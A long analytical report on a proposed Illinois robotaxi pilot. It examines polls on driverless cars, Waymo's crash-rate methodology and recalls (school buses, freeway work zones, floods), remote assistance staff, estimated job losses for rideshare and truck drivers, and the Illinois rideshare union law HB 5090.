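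### Whether opinion changes once the cars arrive

The best evidence for a change in opinion comes from San Francisco. GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) compares two polls of voters on allowing driverless passenger service in the city. Support rose from 44% in September 2023 to 67% in July 2025, while opposition fell from 51% to 29%. GrowSF is an advocacy group that welcomed the result, but the change is far larger than sampling error. Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars* describes a 2026 San Francisco Chronicle poll of 1,077 registered voters. In that poll, 42% called self-driving cars a good thing, 18% reacted negatively, and 39% had mixed feelings, which a question offering only support or opposition would not have recorded.

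GrowSF attributes the change in opinion to familiarity and Waymo's record. The departure of Cruise, a rival whose robotaxis had drawn many complaints, may also have contributed. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, the month after the first poll, so by 2025 voters were mostly judging Waymo.

Comparisons between cities are weaker evidence. Kothari's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* describes a survey of more than 3,000 consumers in which 52% of people in Waymo's service areas thought robotaxis should be legal, compared with 34% elsewhere. But Waymo chose those cities, and it had good reason to start where people and politicians were already friendly. Pew's finding that 40% of past riders would be extremely or very comfortable in a driverless car, compared with 5% of everyone else, has the same problem, because a ride may reassure people but nervous people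 also avoid taking one.

In Los Angeles, familiarity has not quickly settled doubts about safety. Waymo had been open to the public there for more than a year when researchers surveyed 1,280 county residents between February and May 2026. According to USC Schaeffer's *Rise of the Machines* (2026), only 9% considered autonomous vehicles safe from accidents, the lowest rating of any form of transportation. Uber and Lyft rated only slightly higher, at 12%. Residents considered robotaxis safer than Uber or Lyft from harassment and crime, and women accounted for nearly all of that difference.

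In Texas, an advocacy group's poll, reported in FOX 4's *Poll* (2026), found that 36% of respondents in Austin considered autonomous vehicles safe, compared with 25% in Dallas and 22% in Houston. Austin has had Waymo's service the longest, which fits the idea that people slowly get used to the cars, but most respondents there still did not consider them safe.

National opinion of driverless cars may also be improving a little. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2025), a September survey, found that 25% of Americans were enthusiastic about them. By the following May the share had risen to 32%, an increase slightly larger than sampling error would usually explain.

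Denver, where Waymo has only recently arrived, has winters more like Chicago's. In an August 2026 survey of 400 likely voters there, 58% said they were unlikely to ride in an autonomous taxi, 32% said they were likely to, and 10% already had, according to Axios' *Poll* (2026). Denver voters may come to support the cars as San Franciscans did, but 51% of San Francisco voters were still opposed in September 2023, more than a year after driverless cars began carrying passengers there. If Illinois passed the Pilot Project Act in early 2027 and opinion in Chicago changed at the same pace, much of the 23-month pilot could be over before most voters supported the cars.

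## Waymo's safety record and the unions' safety objection

Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million miles with nobody at the wheel by April 2026, when the Illinois Teamsters called driverless cars "untested and dangerous products". Waymo reported that over the first 170 million of those miles, its cars had 92% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had. Waymo (2026) raised the figure to 94% in June, and by October the company was using 95% in its Illinois advertisement.

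"Untested" is wrong for Waymo's cars on ordinary city streets in mild weather, but closer to the truth for snow, heavy trucks and the other companies that the Pilot Project Act would admit. Whether the cars are "dangerous" is harder to judge. Their crash record is very good, but federal investigators are examining behavior that barely shows up in crash statistics, especially the cars' repeated passing of stopped school buses.

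### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

The comparison on Waymo's safety page counts only miles without a human driver. Waymo's cars drove 271.3 million such miles through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

Waymo's crash data come from reports it must file with the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). These include very minor bumps. In 41% of the collisions Waymo analyzed, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph. People seldom call the police about such bumps, so comparing all of Waymo's reports with police records would make its cars look much worse than they are. The company therefore compares only crashes that injured someone, set off an airbag, or caused a serious injury or death. For the last group, it requests the police report and counts the crash if officers recorded an incapacitating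 or fatal injury.

A crash counts no matter who caused it or whether the injured person was in the Waymo, in another car or on foot. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data don't list untouched vehicles either. Matching the two sets of data this way is sensible, but if a robotaxi stopped suddenly and two cars behind it hit each other, the comparison would miss the crash.

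The human benchmark comes from police records and traffic estimates for the same counties. It covers passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. Waymo then gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most, since busy streets have more crashes per mile.

The benchmark also has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but two crashed vehicles, while a collision between a Waymo and a human driver adds one vehicle to Waymo's total. The United States has about 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles but only 1.9 crashes, so using the lower number would make any robotaxi fleet look about 70% worse than it is.

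Finally, Waymo adjusts the human crash rate for unreported crashes. Federal researchers estimate that 32% of injury crashes aren't reported to the police, and including them raises the human rate by about 47%. With this correction, human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo has 0.67, which is 82% fewer. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction about 74%. Waymo concedes that a national estimate may not suit every city. The 95% figure for serious injuries doesn't include this correction.

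A Waymo team published this method in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarizes the main papers. Kusano and colleagues (2024) found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. Kusano and colleagues (2025) extended the study to 56.7 million miles and eleven crash types. They found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

The current data have the same pattern. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had 404. The improvement was much smaller for rear-end crashes, 88 compared with 169, probably because a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

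### The 95% figure worked through

Waymo reports that its cars had 94.82% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a difference of 55 crashes. Dividing 55 by 0.9482 gives 58 crashes for human drivers, which leaves three for Waymo. The same calculation works for each city.

| | Driverless miles | Serious crashes at the human rate | Waymo's serious crashes | Reduction in all injury crashes |
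|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 10 | 1 | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 33 | 2 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10 | 0 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 4 | 0 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 2 | 0 | 87% |
| All five | 271.3 million | 58 | 3 | 82% |

(The human figures are rounded, so they don't quite add up.)

With only three crashes, luck could have changed the result noticeably. If crashes follow a Poisson distribution, the usual assumption for rare, independent events, a count of three is consistent at the 95% confidence level with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8. That is 1% to 15% of the 58 crashes expected at the human rate, or a reduction of 85% to 99%.

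The rise from 92% to 95% therefore doesn't prove that the cars got better. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles through December 2025. At the present human rate, 92% fewer serious crashes over that distance would also mean about three crashes. The percentage seems to have risen because the cars drove another 100 million miles without adding to the number of serious crashes.

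The count may still grow, because Waymo marks a crash's severity as unknown if it has not obtained a police report by the time it publishes. In June 2026 a speeding SUV hit a Waymo that was waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, near Phoenix, and the SUV's driver went to the hospital with serious injuries, according to the federal report reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. That crash may be the one serious crash in Waymo's Phoenix total, or the total may not include it yet. But even if five serious crashes were missing, the reduction would be 86%.

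### Why deaths take far more miles

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven far enough. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate at roughly 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles, which would mean three or four deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. If Waymo's cars had been in one fatal crash, the 95% range for their long-run average over that distance would run from almost zero to 5.6. That range includes the human figure, so it would not show whether the cars were safer.

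If driverless cars crash half as often as human drivers, showing it with 95% confidence would take enough miles for human drivers to have about 16 crashes of a given kind and driverless cars about eight. For injury crashes, that is about four million miles, which Waymo drives in a week. For serious injuries, it is about 76 million miles. For deaths, at the national rate of 1.25 per 100 million miles, it is about 1.3 billion miles, nearly five times what Waymo has driven so far. The national rate is only a rough guide, since it includes rural roads and freeways. A larger reduction would take fewer miles to show.

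The lack of a figure for deaths therefore doesn't suggest that Waymo is hiding something. Waymo's 95% figure includes deaths, but there are too few to affect it much, so it would be wrong to present it as a 95% reduction in deaths.

### Company figures and independent checks

The obvious objection is that Waymo wrote the studies. The best answer comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization that car insurers fund. Researchers led by Eric Teoh reviewed the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024 for IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). After removing duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, they judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of 736 crashes to the police.

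Waymo's cars had 64 of those crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Their rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places, and 81% lower for crashes with injuries. The injury result is almost identical to Waymo's own, although the researchers used a different method. By city, the overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

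IIHS still had to rely on Waymo for mileage and crash descriptions. Its president, David Harkey, concluded that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but that the federal data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Waymo is unlikely to be hiding crashes on a large scale, because doing so would break federal reporting rules.

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing* describes a study of insurance claims that the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo, covering 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the general driving population. Compared with recent human-driven cars with modern safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the result is not mainly due to comparing new cars with old ones.

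ABATE of Illinois, the motorcyclists' group, wants companies to make their data public, which would make it harder for them to pick flattering figures. Waymo already publishes much of what ABATE would need, including its miles, its list of crashes and the human benchmarks. In those data, Waymo's cars had eight injury crashes involving motorcyclists, where human drivers would have had about 43.

Still, Waymo's advertising is selective, citing the 95% reduction in serious injuries but omitting the smaller reductions for more common crashes. Its competitors disclose less. IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for Zoox or any other company, because only Waymo provided its driverless mileage. The Pilot Project Act would admit those companies too, without requiring them to report their mileage.

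The unions also care which human drivers Waymo compares its cars with. Waymo's benchmark is the average for everyone on the road, including people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. A robotaxi in Chicago would often replace a rideshare or taxi driver, who may be safer or more dangerous than average. Waymo acknowledges a comparison with professional drivers would be useful but argues no public data allow one across a wide range of crashes. Its figures therefore can't show that a robotaxi is safer than an experienced, sober driver who knows the city.

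A smaller objection is that robotaxis often travel with nobody inside to get hurt, which probably lowers their injury figures a little. But airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were also down 82%.

### Crashes that other drivers cause

Opponents can find hundreds of Waymo crashes in the federal reports, but the raw count is weak evidence of danger because it rises as the fleet grows and the reports do not assign fault. In August 2026, a driver in Denver rear-ended a Waymo that, according to the company, had yielded to a pedestrian. Police cited the human driver for following too closely (Metzger, 2026, *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*).

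The same caution applies to the worst recent crashes. In July, a woman was critically injured in Los Angeles in a crash involving a Waymo. Waymo said another car hit her as she pushed a cart across the street, then swerved into the opposite lane and struck the Waymo (ABC7 San Francisco, *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California*, 2026).

On 7 August a man died in Dallas after an SUV threw him against an empty Waymo. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, reported the details Waymo and the police released. The robotaxi was going about 24 mph when it detected the man 150 feet ahead, on the far side of the road, and began to slow. The SUV hit him at about 35 mph and threw him about 30 feet, into the Waymo's lane. He struck the left rear side of the robotaxi, which had slowed to about 5 mph. Police said nobody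 was at fault.

A human driver in the Waymo's place probably could not have done better. Dallas is not yet among the five areas in Waymo's comparison, so this death will not affect the published rate unless the company adds the city.

### Freeways, floods and snow

In its Illinois advertisement, Waymo praises its cars for "navigating multi-lane expressways" and gives the 95% figure in the next sentence. The comparison behind that figure excludes freeways, where Waymo says it has driven too few miles to compare. Its cars also failed on freeways in the spring of 2026.

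NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filled in, describes six occasions in April when the company's cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven more cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. The software had either failed to recognize the construction zone or given more weight to avoiding another hazard. Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day, recalled 3,871 vehicles and began returning to freeways on 25 June after updating the software. The filing mentions no injuries, but a car driving at speed among road workers endangers them, and they could well be union members.

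Another recall followed an incident on 20 April, when an empty Waymo detected water on a flooded road with a 40 mph limit and slowed down but didn't stop, as it should have. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo said that it began keeping its cars off such roads the same day when flooding was likely, while it worked on a permanent fix. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, including some with the sixth generation of Waymo's driving system, which is also in the Ojai vans it has brought to Chicago. Almost all the cars in the investigations described below used the fifth generation.

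The lack of data on snow is a bigger gap in the evidence for Chicago. Waymo acknowledges on its safety page that the cities in its comparison have no appreciable snowfall, so neither the human nor the driverless figures cover snowy roads. Waymo spokesperson Chris Bonelli told Abou-Rizk in April that the company already served cities with annual snow and freezing temperatures. That is hard to reconcile with the list in the same article, which shows full service only in five mostly warm states. Bonelli may have been counting tests with people at the wheel, or cities where it snows a little.

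Denver is the only snowy city that Waymo's Illinois advertisement lists as having fully autonomous rides. Waymo added Denver after April, so the service there has not run through a whole winter. Waymo's winter tests in other cities used a safety driver, so they did not produce driverless crash data. The coming winter in Denver should be informative, but snow there often melts within days, while Chicago can have weeks of ice, narrowed streets and buried lane markings.

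Quartz (2026) also noted that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Snow covers some of the mapped features. Waymo could keep the cars off the road during a storm, as it did during the floods. That would be safe, but it would leave passengers without a ride on the days they might need one most, and it would hurt Representative Kam Buckner's plan to connect South Side residents to trains.

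### School buses

The school bus violations are the unions' best evidence, because they continued after Waymo announced a fix. After media reports, NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 titled *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The Austin school district documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop operating when children were traveling to and from school. Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped operating at those times and whether it planned a recall.

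Waymo filed a recall in December. It explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars have a rule for getting out of the way of buses, and that a software release in August changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car would stop for a school bus with flashing lights, wrongly register that it was blocking the bus, and drive on. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It counted 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

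The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate companies, described a violation after the fix. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus on the morning of 12 January. It then sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

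Five human drivers also passed that bus, and of the six vehicles, the NTSB recorded only the Waymo as stopping before it passed. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses, but the filing does not give the numbers. Without a rate per encounter, readers cannot tell whether the robotaxis are worse than human drivers.

Even so, the fault is more worrying than a similar number of careless drivers would be, because one software release put it into more than 3,000 cars. A good correction can reach them all just as quickly, which is an advantage over human drivers, but this one seems not to have been good enough. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the agency began examining on 6 November 2026 whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*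 (2026) reported that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the known incidents came after Waymo said it had finished the update. NHTSA has not yet reached a conclusion.

All of this is consistent with the low injury rate. A car can pass many school buses before a child steps in front of it, so dangerous behavior may cause no crashes for a long time. A regulator therefore needs the power to act on violations as well as injuries, which the Pilot Project Act would not give Illinois.

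### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reconstructs the crash from video. The girl got out of a car waiting in a line of traffic and ran across the street between that car and the SUV in front. The Waymo was coming the other way at 17 mph. It braked, hit her with its front right corner and stopped almost immediately. She walked to the curb, reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

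Waymo says the car had slowed to under 6 mph when it hit the child, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. The company's model, which McGraw Hill's *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026) describes as peer-reviewed, estimates that a human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. If both numbers are right, the impact would have carried more than five times as much energy with a human driver, because energy rises with the square of speed.

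But the model does not show whether the car should have been going 17 mph. The limit there was 25 mph, and a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. It was drop-off time, with children, double-parked cars and a crossing guard nearby. A cautious parent might have driven more slowly, which would have made quick braking less important. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the surroundings. Neither agency has published a final finding.

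The Teamsters can fairly cite the case as a reason for scrutiny, but it is poor evidence that human drivers are safer and may turn out to be evidence that they are less safe.

### Blocked streets and remote staff

In *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, Hawkins reports that some safety advocates consider the company's data incomplete. One clear gap is the harm a robotaxi can cause by blocking a road. If a stopped Waymo delays a fire engine, for example, crash rates don't include the delay.

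During a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars blocked streets and the company suspended its service. Waymo later said that its cars normally treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but that some had sent remote staff requests for confirmation, which piled up. A test with ten vehicles would probably not have revealed this problem, because it arose from many cars needing help at once. A Chicago snowstorm could cause a similar surge in requests.

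The Teamsters also cite the Waymo that blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. The union describes the incident accurately, but an emergency services spokesperson told Axios that it did not affect the overall response. There is no evidence that patients suffered, though readers of the union's account may assume they did.

A later case in Dallas looks worse for the company. After a fatal gas explosion at an apartment building, an empty Waymo was in the way of emergency crews, and a deputy constable had to get in and drive it off. DeLatte (2026) reported this from body camera video in *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*. Moving the car took an officer away from the emergency. The Pilot Project Act would require companies to tell police and firefighters how to move a vehicle, but it would not limit how long a vehicle may block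 them.

Waymo's remote staff respond to requests from the cars and can suggest a path, but the company says they do not steer or brake. Mauricio Peña, its chief safety officer, told a US Senate committee in February 2026 that some of them work in the Philippines. This drew complaints about security, the delay in long-distance connections, and people without American driver's licenses guiding cars on US roads.

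The known cases give little support to the idea that the main problem is which country the agents work in. The agent who gave the wrong answer about the Austin school bus was in Michigan, as was the one who called 911 after the crash in Santa Monica. The quality of the answers and the number of staff on duty seem to matter more. Waymo is right to distinguish advice from driving, but advice can determine what the car does. In Austin, the car had stopped correctly, then drove past the bus because the agent's one-word answer was wrong.

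The crash figures measure the whole system, including the people who assist the vehicles remotely, so remote help does not make the figures misleading. But the record does depend on staffing. If a company expanded faster than it hired and trained remote agents, its earlier record would be a less reliable guide to its future safety.

### What robotaxis can show about driverless trucks

Waymo's record offers little evidence about driverless trucks, the Teamsters' other main concern. The company's comparison covers passenger cars on surface streets, while long-haul trucks spend most of their time on freeways. A loaded tractor-trailer can weigh 80,000 pounds, about sixteen times as much as one of Waymo's Jaguars, and does far more damage in a crash at the same speed. It also needs much more room to stop, bends in the middle, and has a trailer that blocks the view of part of the road.

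The human benchmark would have to change too. Truck drivers need a commercial license and face federal limits on their hours and stricter rules on alcohol. If they crash less often per mile than the average motorist on the same roads, a driverless truck would have to meet a higher standard than a robotaxi does. A fair test would compare driverless trucks' crashes per mile, by severity, with those of human truckers on the same routes. Aurora's trucks also run on different software from Waymo's cars, so a good result for one company would not show that the other's vehicles are safe.

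The robotaxi record rules out the broad claim that no machine can drive safely among people. Software has driven hundreds of millions of miles among pedestrians and cyclists and through busy intersections, with far fewer injuries than human drivers cause. That makes safe driverless trucks more plausible than they were ten years ago. The record is most relevant to light delivery vans, which use the same city streets and are not much heavier than a large car. For the beverage trucks that some Teamsters drive in Chicago, it is a reason to run a careful trial with a safety driver on board, which the Pilot Project Act does not require.

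## Rideshare and trucking jobs, and the Illinois law on rideshare unions

A robotaxi pilot would affect rideshare drivers in and around Chicago before most other workers, because Waymo sells the same service they do. Illinois has more than 100,000 rideshare drivers, many of them part-time. The truck and delivery drivers whom the Teamsters represent face a later and less certain threat. In August 2026 Illinois gave rideshare drivers the right to unionize, but the law gives their union little power over driverless cars.

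### Who would lose work first

Union leaders and Senator Ram Villivalam, who sponsored the union law, gave the figure of more than 100,000 in a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats. The figure is not an official count. The main federal survey of jobs by occupation leaves out the self-employed, so it misses nearly all Uber and Lyft drivers.

The rideshare union law should soon provide a better count of drivers. Companies must list every driver who gave at least 10 rides in the past six months, and the Illinois Labor Relations Board must publish how many of them gave at least the median number of rides. The first lists were due by 5 November.

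More than 60% of rideshare drivers live in zip codes with incomes below the Illinois median, according to SEIU Local 1's *In final hours of 2026 Illinois Legislative Session…History Made* (2026). The figure reflects neighborhood incomes rather than the drivers' own, but it suggests that many would struggle if they lost work.

Taxi drivers compete with rideshare drivers for passengers, so a pilot would affect both groups at the same time. There are far fewer taxi drivers, and they have already lost much of their business to Uber and Lyft.

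The risk to transit workers is less direct. CBS News' *Labor unions pressure Gov. JB Pritzker to reject bill* reports that a labor federation wrote to the governor that self-driving cars would put transit workers out of a job. That would happen only if the CTA bought driverless buses or if robotaxis drew away enough passengers for the agency to cut service.

Truck and delivery drivers are the largest group nationally. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts roughly 2.2 million heavy truck drivers and a million light truck drivers. Illinois has about 4% of the country's jobs, so a proportional share would be around 88,000 heavy truck drivers and 40,000 light truck drivers. The pilot is limited to three separate areas, which rules out long driverless hauls, so local delivery drivers would be affected before long-haul truckers. Rideshare drivers would probably be affected before either group.

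### Where the job-loss figures come from

Opponents have put the number of threatened workers anywhere from thousands to millions. The Illinois Drivers Alliance, through which SEIU Local 1 and the machinists' union organized rideshare drivers, warned that thousands of workers across the state were at risk. Tom Stiede of the Teamsters wrote that millions were, but he did not limit his claim to Illinois.

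The figure of "hundreds of thousands" of jobs does not appear to come from a study. Adding the 100,000 rideshare drivers in Illinois to the estimates for truck drivers gives about 230,000, which would fit the figure. But that total is roughly the number of people in the state who drive cars and trucks for a living or for extra income, and a five-county pilot would not displace all of them.

Tim Drea, the state AFL-CIO president, was more careful, admitting to The Center Square that he did not know the number.

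SEIU's estimate that each driverless car replaces four drivers has a clearer basis. The Urban Legend (2026), a student newspaper, quoted Avedian, a driver who writes about the industry, as saying that a Waymo can drive 22 hours a day and so replaces three to four people. Driving 22 hours a day adds up to 154 hours a week, or 3.85 full-time jobs at 40 hours each, which is close to SEIU's figure.

However, a car that can work 22 hours a day will not have passengers the whole time. Waymo said in the spring that its cars drove more than four million miles a week, and its May recall covered 3,871 vehicles, which works out to a little over 1,000 miles per car per week. At an average city speed of 15 mph, a human driver who kept moving for 40 hours would cover 600 miles, and one who spent a quarter of the shift waiting would cover 450. Each Waymo therefore does the work of about two full-time drivers.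 This estimate is rough, since the assumed speed may be wrong and some recalled cars may not have been in regular service, but four drivers per car looks more like an upper limit than an average.

Waymo's promise of hundreds of full-time jobs in the Chicago area is hard to check, and nothing in the bill would hold the company to it. Its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, has said that Waymo will still need people as technicians and operators (Burleigh, 2026). Landymore (2026) describes former Lyft drivers who now clean and service the company's robotaxis.

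The best estimate of how many such jobs a fleet needs comes from George Washington University. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) summarizes a 2024 study by Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston, who observed commercial services, read company and regulatory documents and interviewed 27 experts. In their models, replacing a traditional taxi service with robotaxis cut frontline jobs by 57% to 76%, and the remaining jobs tended to pay better. The result depends mainly on how many cars each worker can support. A 2026 study by Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston found that automation spreads a taxi driver's tasks among cleaners, mechanics, remote staff and others, but did not estimate total employment.

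### An illustration with 1,000 robotaxis

If a company ran 1,000 robotaxis in Cook County, about a quarter of the number of vehicles in Waymo's May recall, they would replace 4,000 full-time driving jobs, assuming four jobs per car. The table illustrates how that number changes under other assumptions and is not a forecast.

| Assumptions | Driving jobs lost | Fleet jobs created | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
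| Four jobs per car | 4,000 | Not counted | 4,000 |
| The same, with fleet jobs | 4,000 | 960–1,720 | 2,280–3,040 |
| The same, if a quarter of rides are new | 3,000 | 960–1,720 | 1,280–2,040 |
| Two jobs per car, with fleet jobs and new rides | 1,500 | 480–860 | 640–1,020 |

The estimate of fleet jobs uses the George Washington ratio, under which a robotaxi service needs 24% to 43% as many frontline workers as the service it replaces. "New" rides are trips that people would not otherwise have taken with a human driver, and the figure of a quarter for their share of rides is an assumption. Some of those passengers might otherwise have taken buses or trains, so part of the job loss could fall on transit workers.

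The lower fleet figures are consistent with Waymo's promise of hundreds of jobs. But the model includes remote staff, who may work in Michigan or the Philippines, so Illinois would not get every new job. Drivers who like choosing their own hours also may not want fixed shifts at a depot.

The loss of rideshare work would fall partly on part-time drivers. Drivers earned about $23 an hour and averaged $513 a week on Uber or $318 on Lyft, according to Axios' *What robotaxis will mean for Uber and Lyft drivers* (2025). That works out to about 22 hours a week on Uber and 14 on Lyft, though some people drive for both.

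Four thousand full-time jobs are 160,000 hours of work a week. If the loss fell entirely on people who drove 22 hours a week, about 7,300 of them would lose all their rideshare work. If it were spread evenly over 100,000 drivers, each would lose 1.6 hours of work, or about $37, a week. The real outcome would probably be somewhere in between. Drivers who depend on the busiest parts of Chicago would lose more than those in the suburbs, and some would quit. A count of "jobs lost" therefore leaves out much of the harm, because many drivers would keep working but wait longer between rides and earn less.

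### Drivers' earnings in cities with robotaxis

Nearly all the American evidence on how robotaxis affect rideshare drivers comes from Gridwise, a company that collects data on drivers' earnings. Its findings have changed as Waymo has grown. In April 2025 its chief executive told Axios that drivers in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix were taking as many trips as before. Gridwise's later reports found differences between cities with robotaxis and the country as a whole.

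| Measure | Period | Robotaxi cities | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | July 2024 to July 2025 | Down 3.8% to 6.9% in four cities | Up 1.0% nationally |
| Trips per hour | Late 2024 to late 2025 | Down 5.3% across five cities | Down 2.6% nationally |
| Median company fee per trip | Spring 2024 to spring 2026 | Down 13.8% | Up 19.2% elsewhere |
| Bonus pay per trip | Spring 2024 to spring 2026 | Up 186% | Up 41% elsewhere |

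The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay* reported the hourly pay figures, which fell most in San Francisco. Gridwise Analytics (2026) reported the trip figures in January and also found that hourly pay was falling in three of the five cities while rising nationally. Trips per hour were falling everywhere, so robotaxis could account for at most about half of the decline in the cities where they operate.

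The newest data are more encouraging for drivers in San Francisco. Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* reports that the median fare there stayed at $16.95 over two years, while the rideshare company's fee fell from $3.10 to $1.64 per trip. Drivers earned 16% more per quarter. Uber and Lyft may have given up some income to keep enough drivers while competing with Waymo.

But the gain may partly reflect which drivers stayed. If people who drove only a few hours quit, the average would rise even if nobody's pay improved. Drivers in Los Angeles did worse, working less and earning less overall since Waymo arrived, according to Gridwise's analysis as reported by Tidmarsh (2026) in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*. The companies' fee rate there fell by only 3.3%, compared with 46.3% in San Francisco.

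Gridwise acknowledges that its comparison cannot separate the effect of robotaxis from the effects of other changes in each market. San Francisco's economy, the number of new drivers and the companies' pay rules all affect earnings. A stronger study would follow the same drivers before and after robotaxis reached their neighborhoods and include those who quit.

A study in Wuhan, China, comes closer to that. Yu et al. collected more than 200,000 daily observations of taxi drivers and their income around the introduction of Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service. They used a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a less affected group over the same period. Robotaxis reduced taxi drivers' average daily income by 10.9% in the short run. In a separate survey, drivers linked the robotaxis to longer hours, more stress and looking for other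 work. This is the best evidence that robotaxis can reduce drivers' income, but Wuhan's taxi market differs from Chicago's, and a short-run study cannot show whether incomes later recovered.

In San Francisco, however, taxi and limousine firms employed 7% more people in 2024 than a year earlier, and their total pay rose 14%, according to official figures. Waymo may have increased overall demand for rides. But the figures largely leave out self-employed Uber and Lyft drivers, and Waymo's service was much smaller then.

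The evidence from Atlanta is even weaker. The rideshare drivers' union there reports lower pay and longer waits since Waymo arrived in June 2025, but it has collected no hard data, only complaints and screenshots from a drivers' group chat (Landymore, 2026, *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay*).

These studies suggest that Chicago drivers would likely lose some income, perhaps several percent in the early years if a large fleet arrived. They do not support a prediction of sudden mass unemployment. Robotaxi rides still cost more than ordinary ride-hailing in the United States, as Salvador notes, which slows the shift to robotaxis. If the price fell below Uber's, present data would not reliably predict the effect on drivers.

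### House Bill 5090

Governor JB Pritzker signed HB 5090, the rideshare union law, on 7 August 2026, and it took effect immediately. It had passed early on 1 June, at the end of the same spring session in which the Pilot Project Act stalled. Illinois became the third state to let rideshare drivers bargain collectively, after California and Massachusetts, according to *Rideshare unionization, drug-pricing oversight, plastic pellet and light pollution bills become law* (Hancock, Moore and Nowicki, 2026).

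Companies treat rideshare drivers as independent contractors, and contractors who agree on prices together can violate antitrust law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Transportation Network Driver Labor Relations Act* (HB 5090) addresses this problem by having the state supervise the bargaining and approve the resulting agreement. Bargaining is "sectoral", meaning one agreement covers drivers across the industry instead of only those at one company.

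A union starts by collecting signatures from 10% of active drivers, which entitles it to a contact list. Once it has signatures from 30%, the state can certify it as the representative of all drivers. If it has less than a majority, a rival has seven days to show 20% support and force an election. "Active" drivers are those at or above the median number of rides, so they make up about half of the people on the companies' lists. If those lists contained 100,000 names, a union would need about 15,000 signatures to be eligible for certification.

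The union and the companies then have 210 days to agree. If they fail, either side can ask for a mediator and later an arbitrator, who can set terms. Drivers who gave at least 100 rides in the previous quarter vote on a negotiated agreement, and the Illinois Department of Labor must approve it. With arbitration, the process could take about 14 months from certification.

Companies pay the state four cents for each ride to cover administration. The fee rises to 20 cents after the state certifies a union, and the extra 16 cents goes to the union for educating drivers, bargaining and enforcing their rights. The companies may not pass the fee on to passengers. The union may not spend its share on lobbying, so it could not use the money to campaign against the Pilot Project Act.

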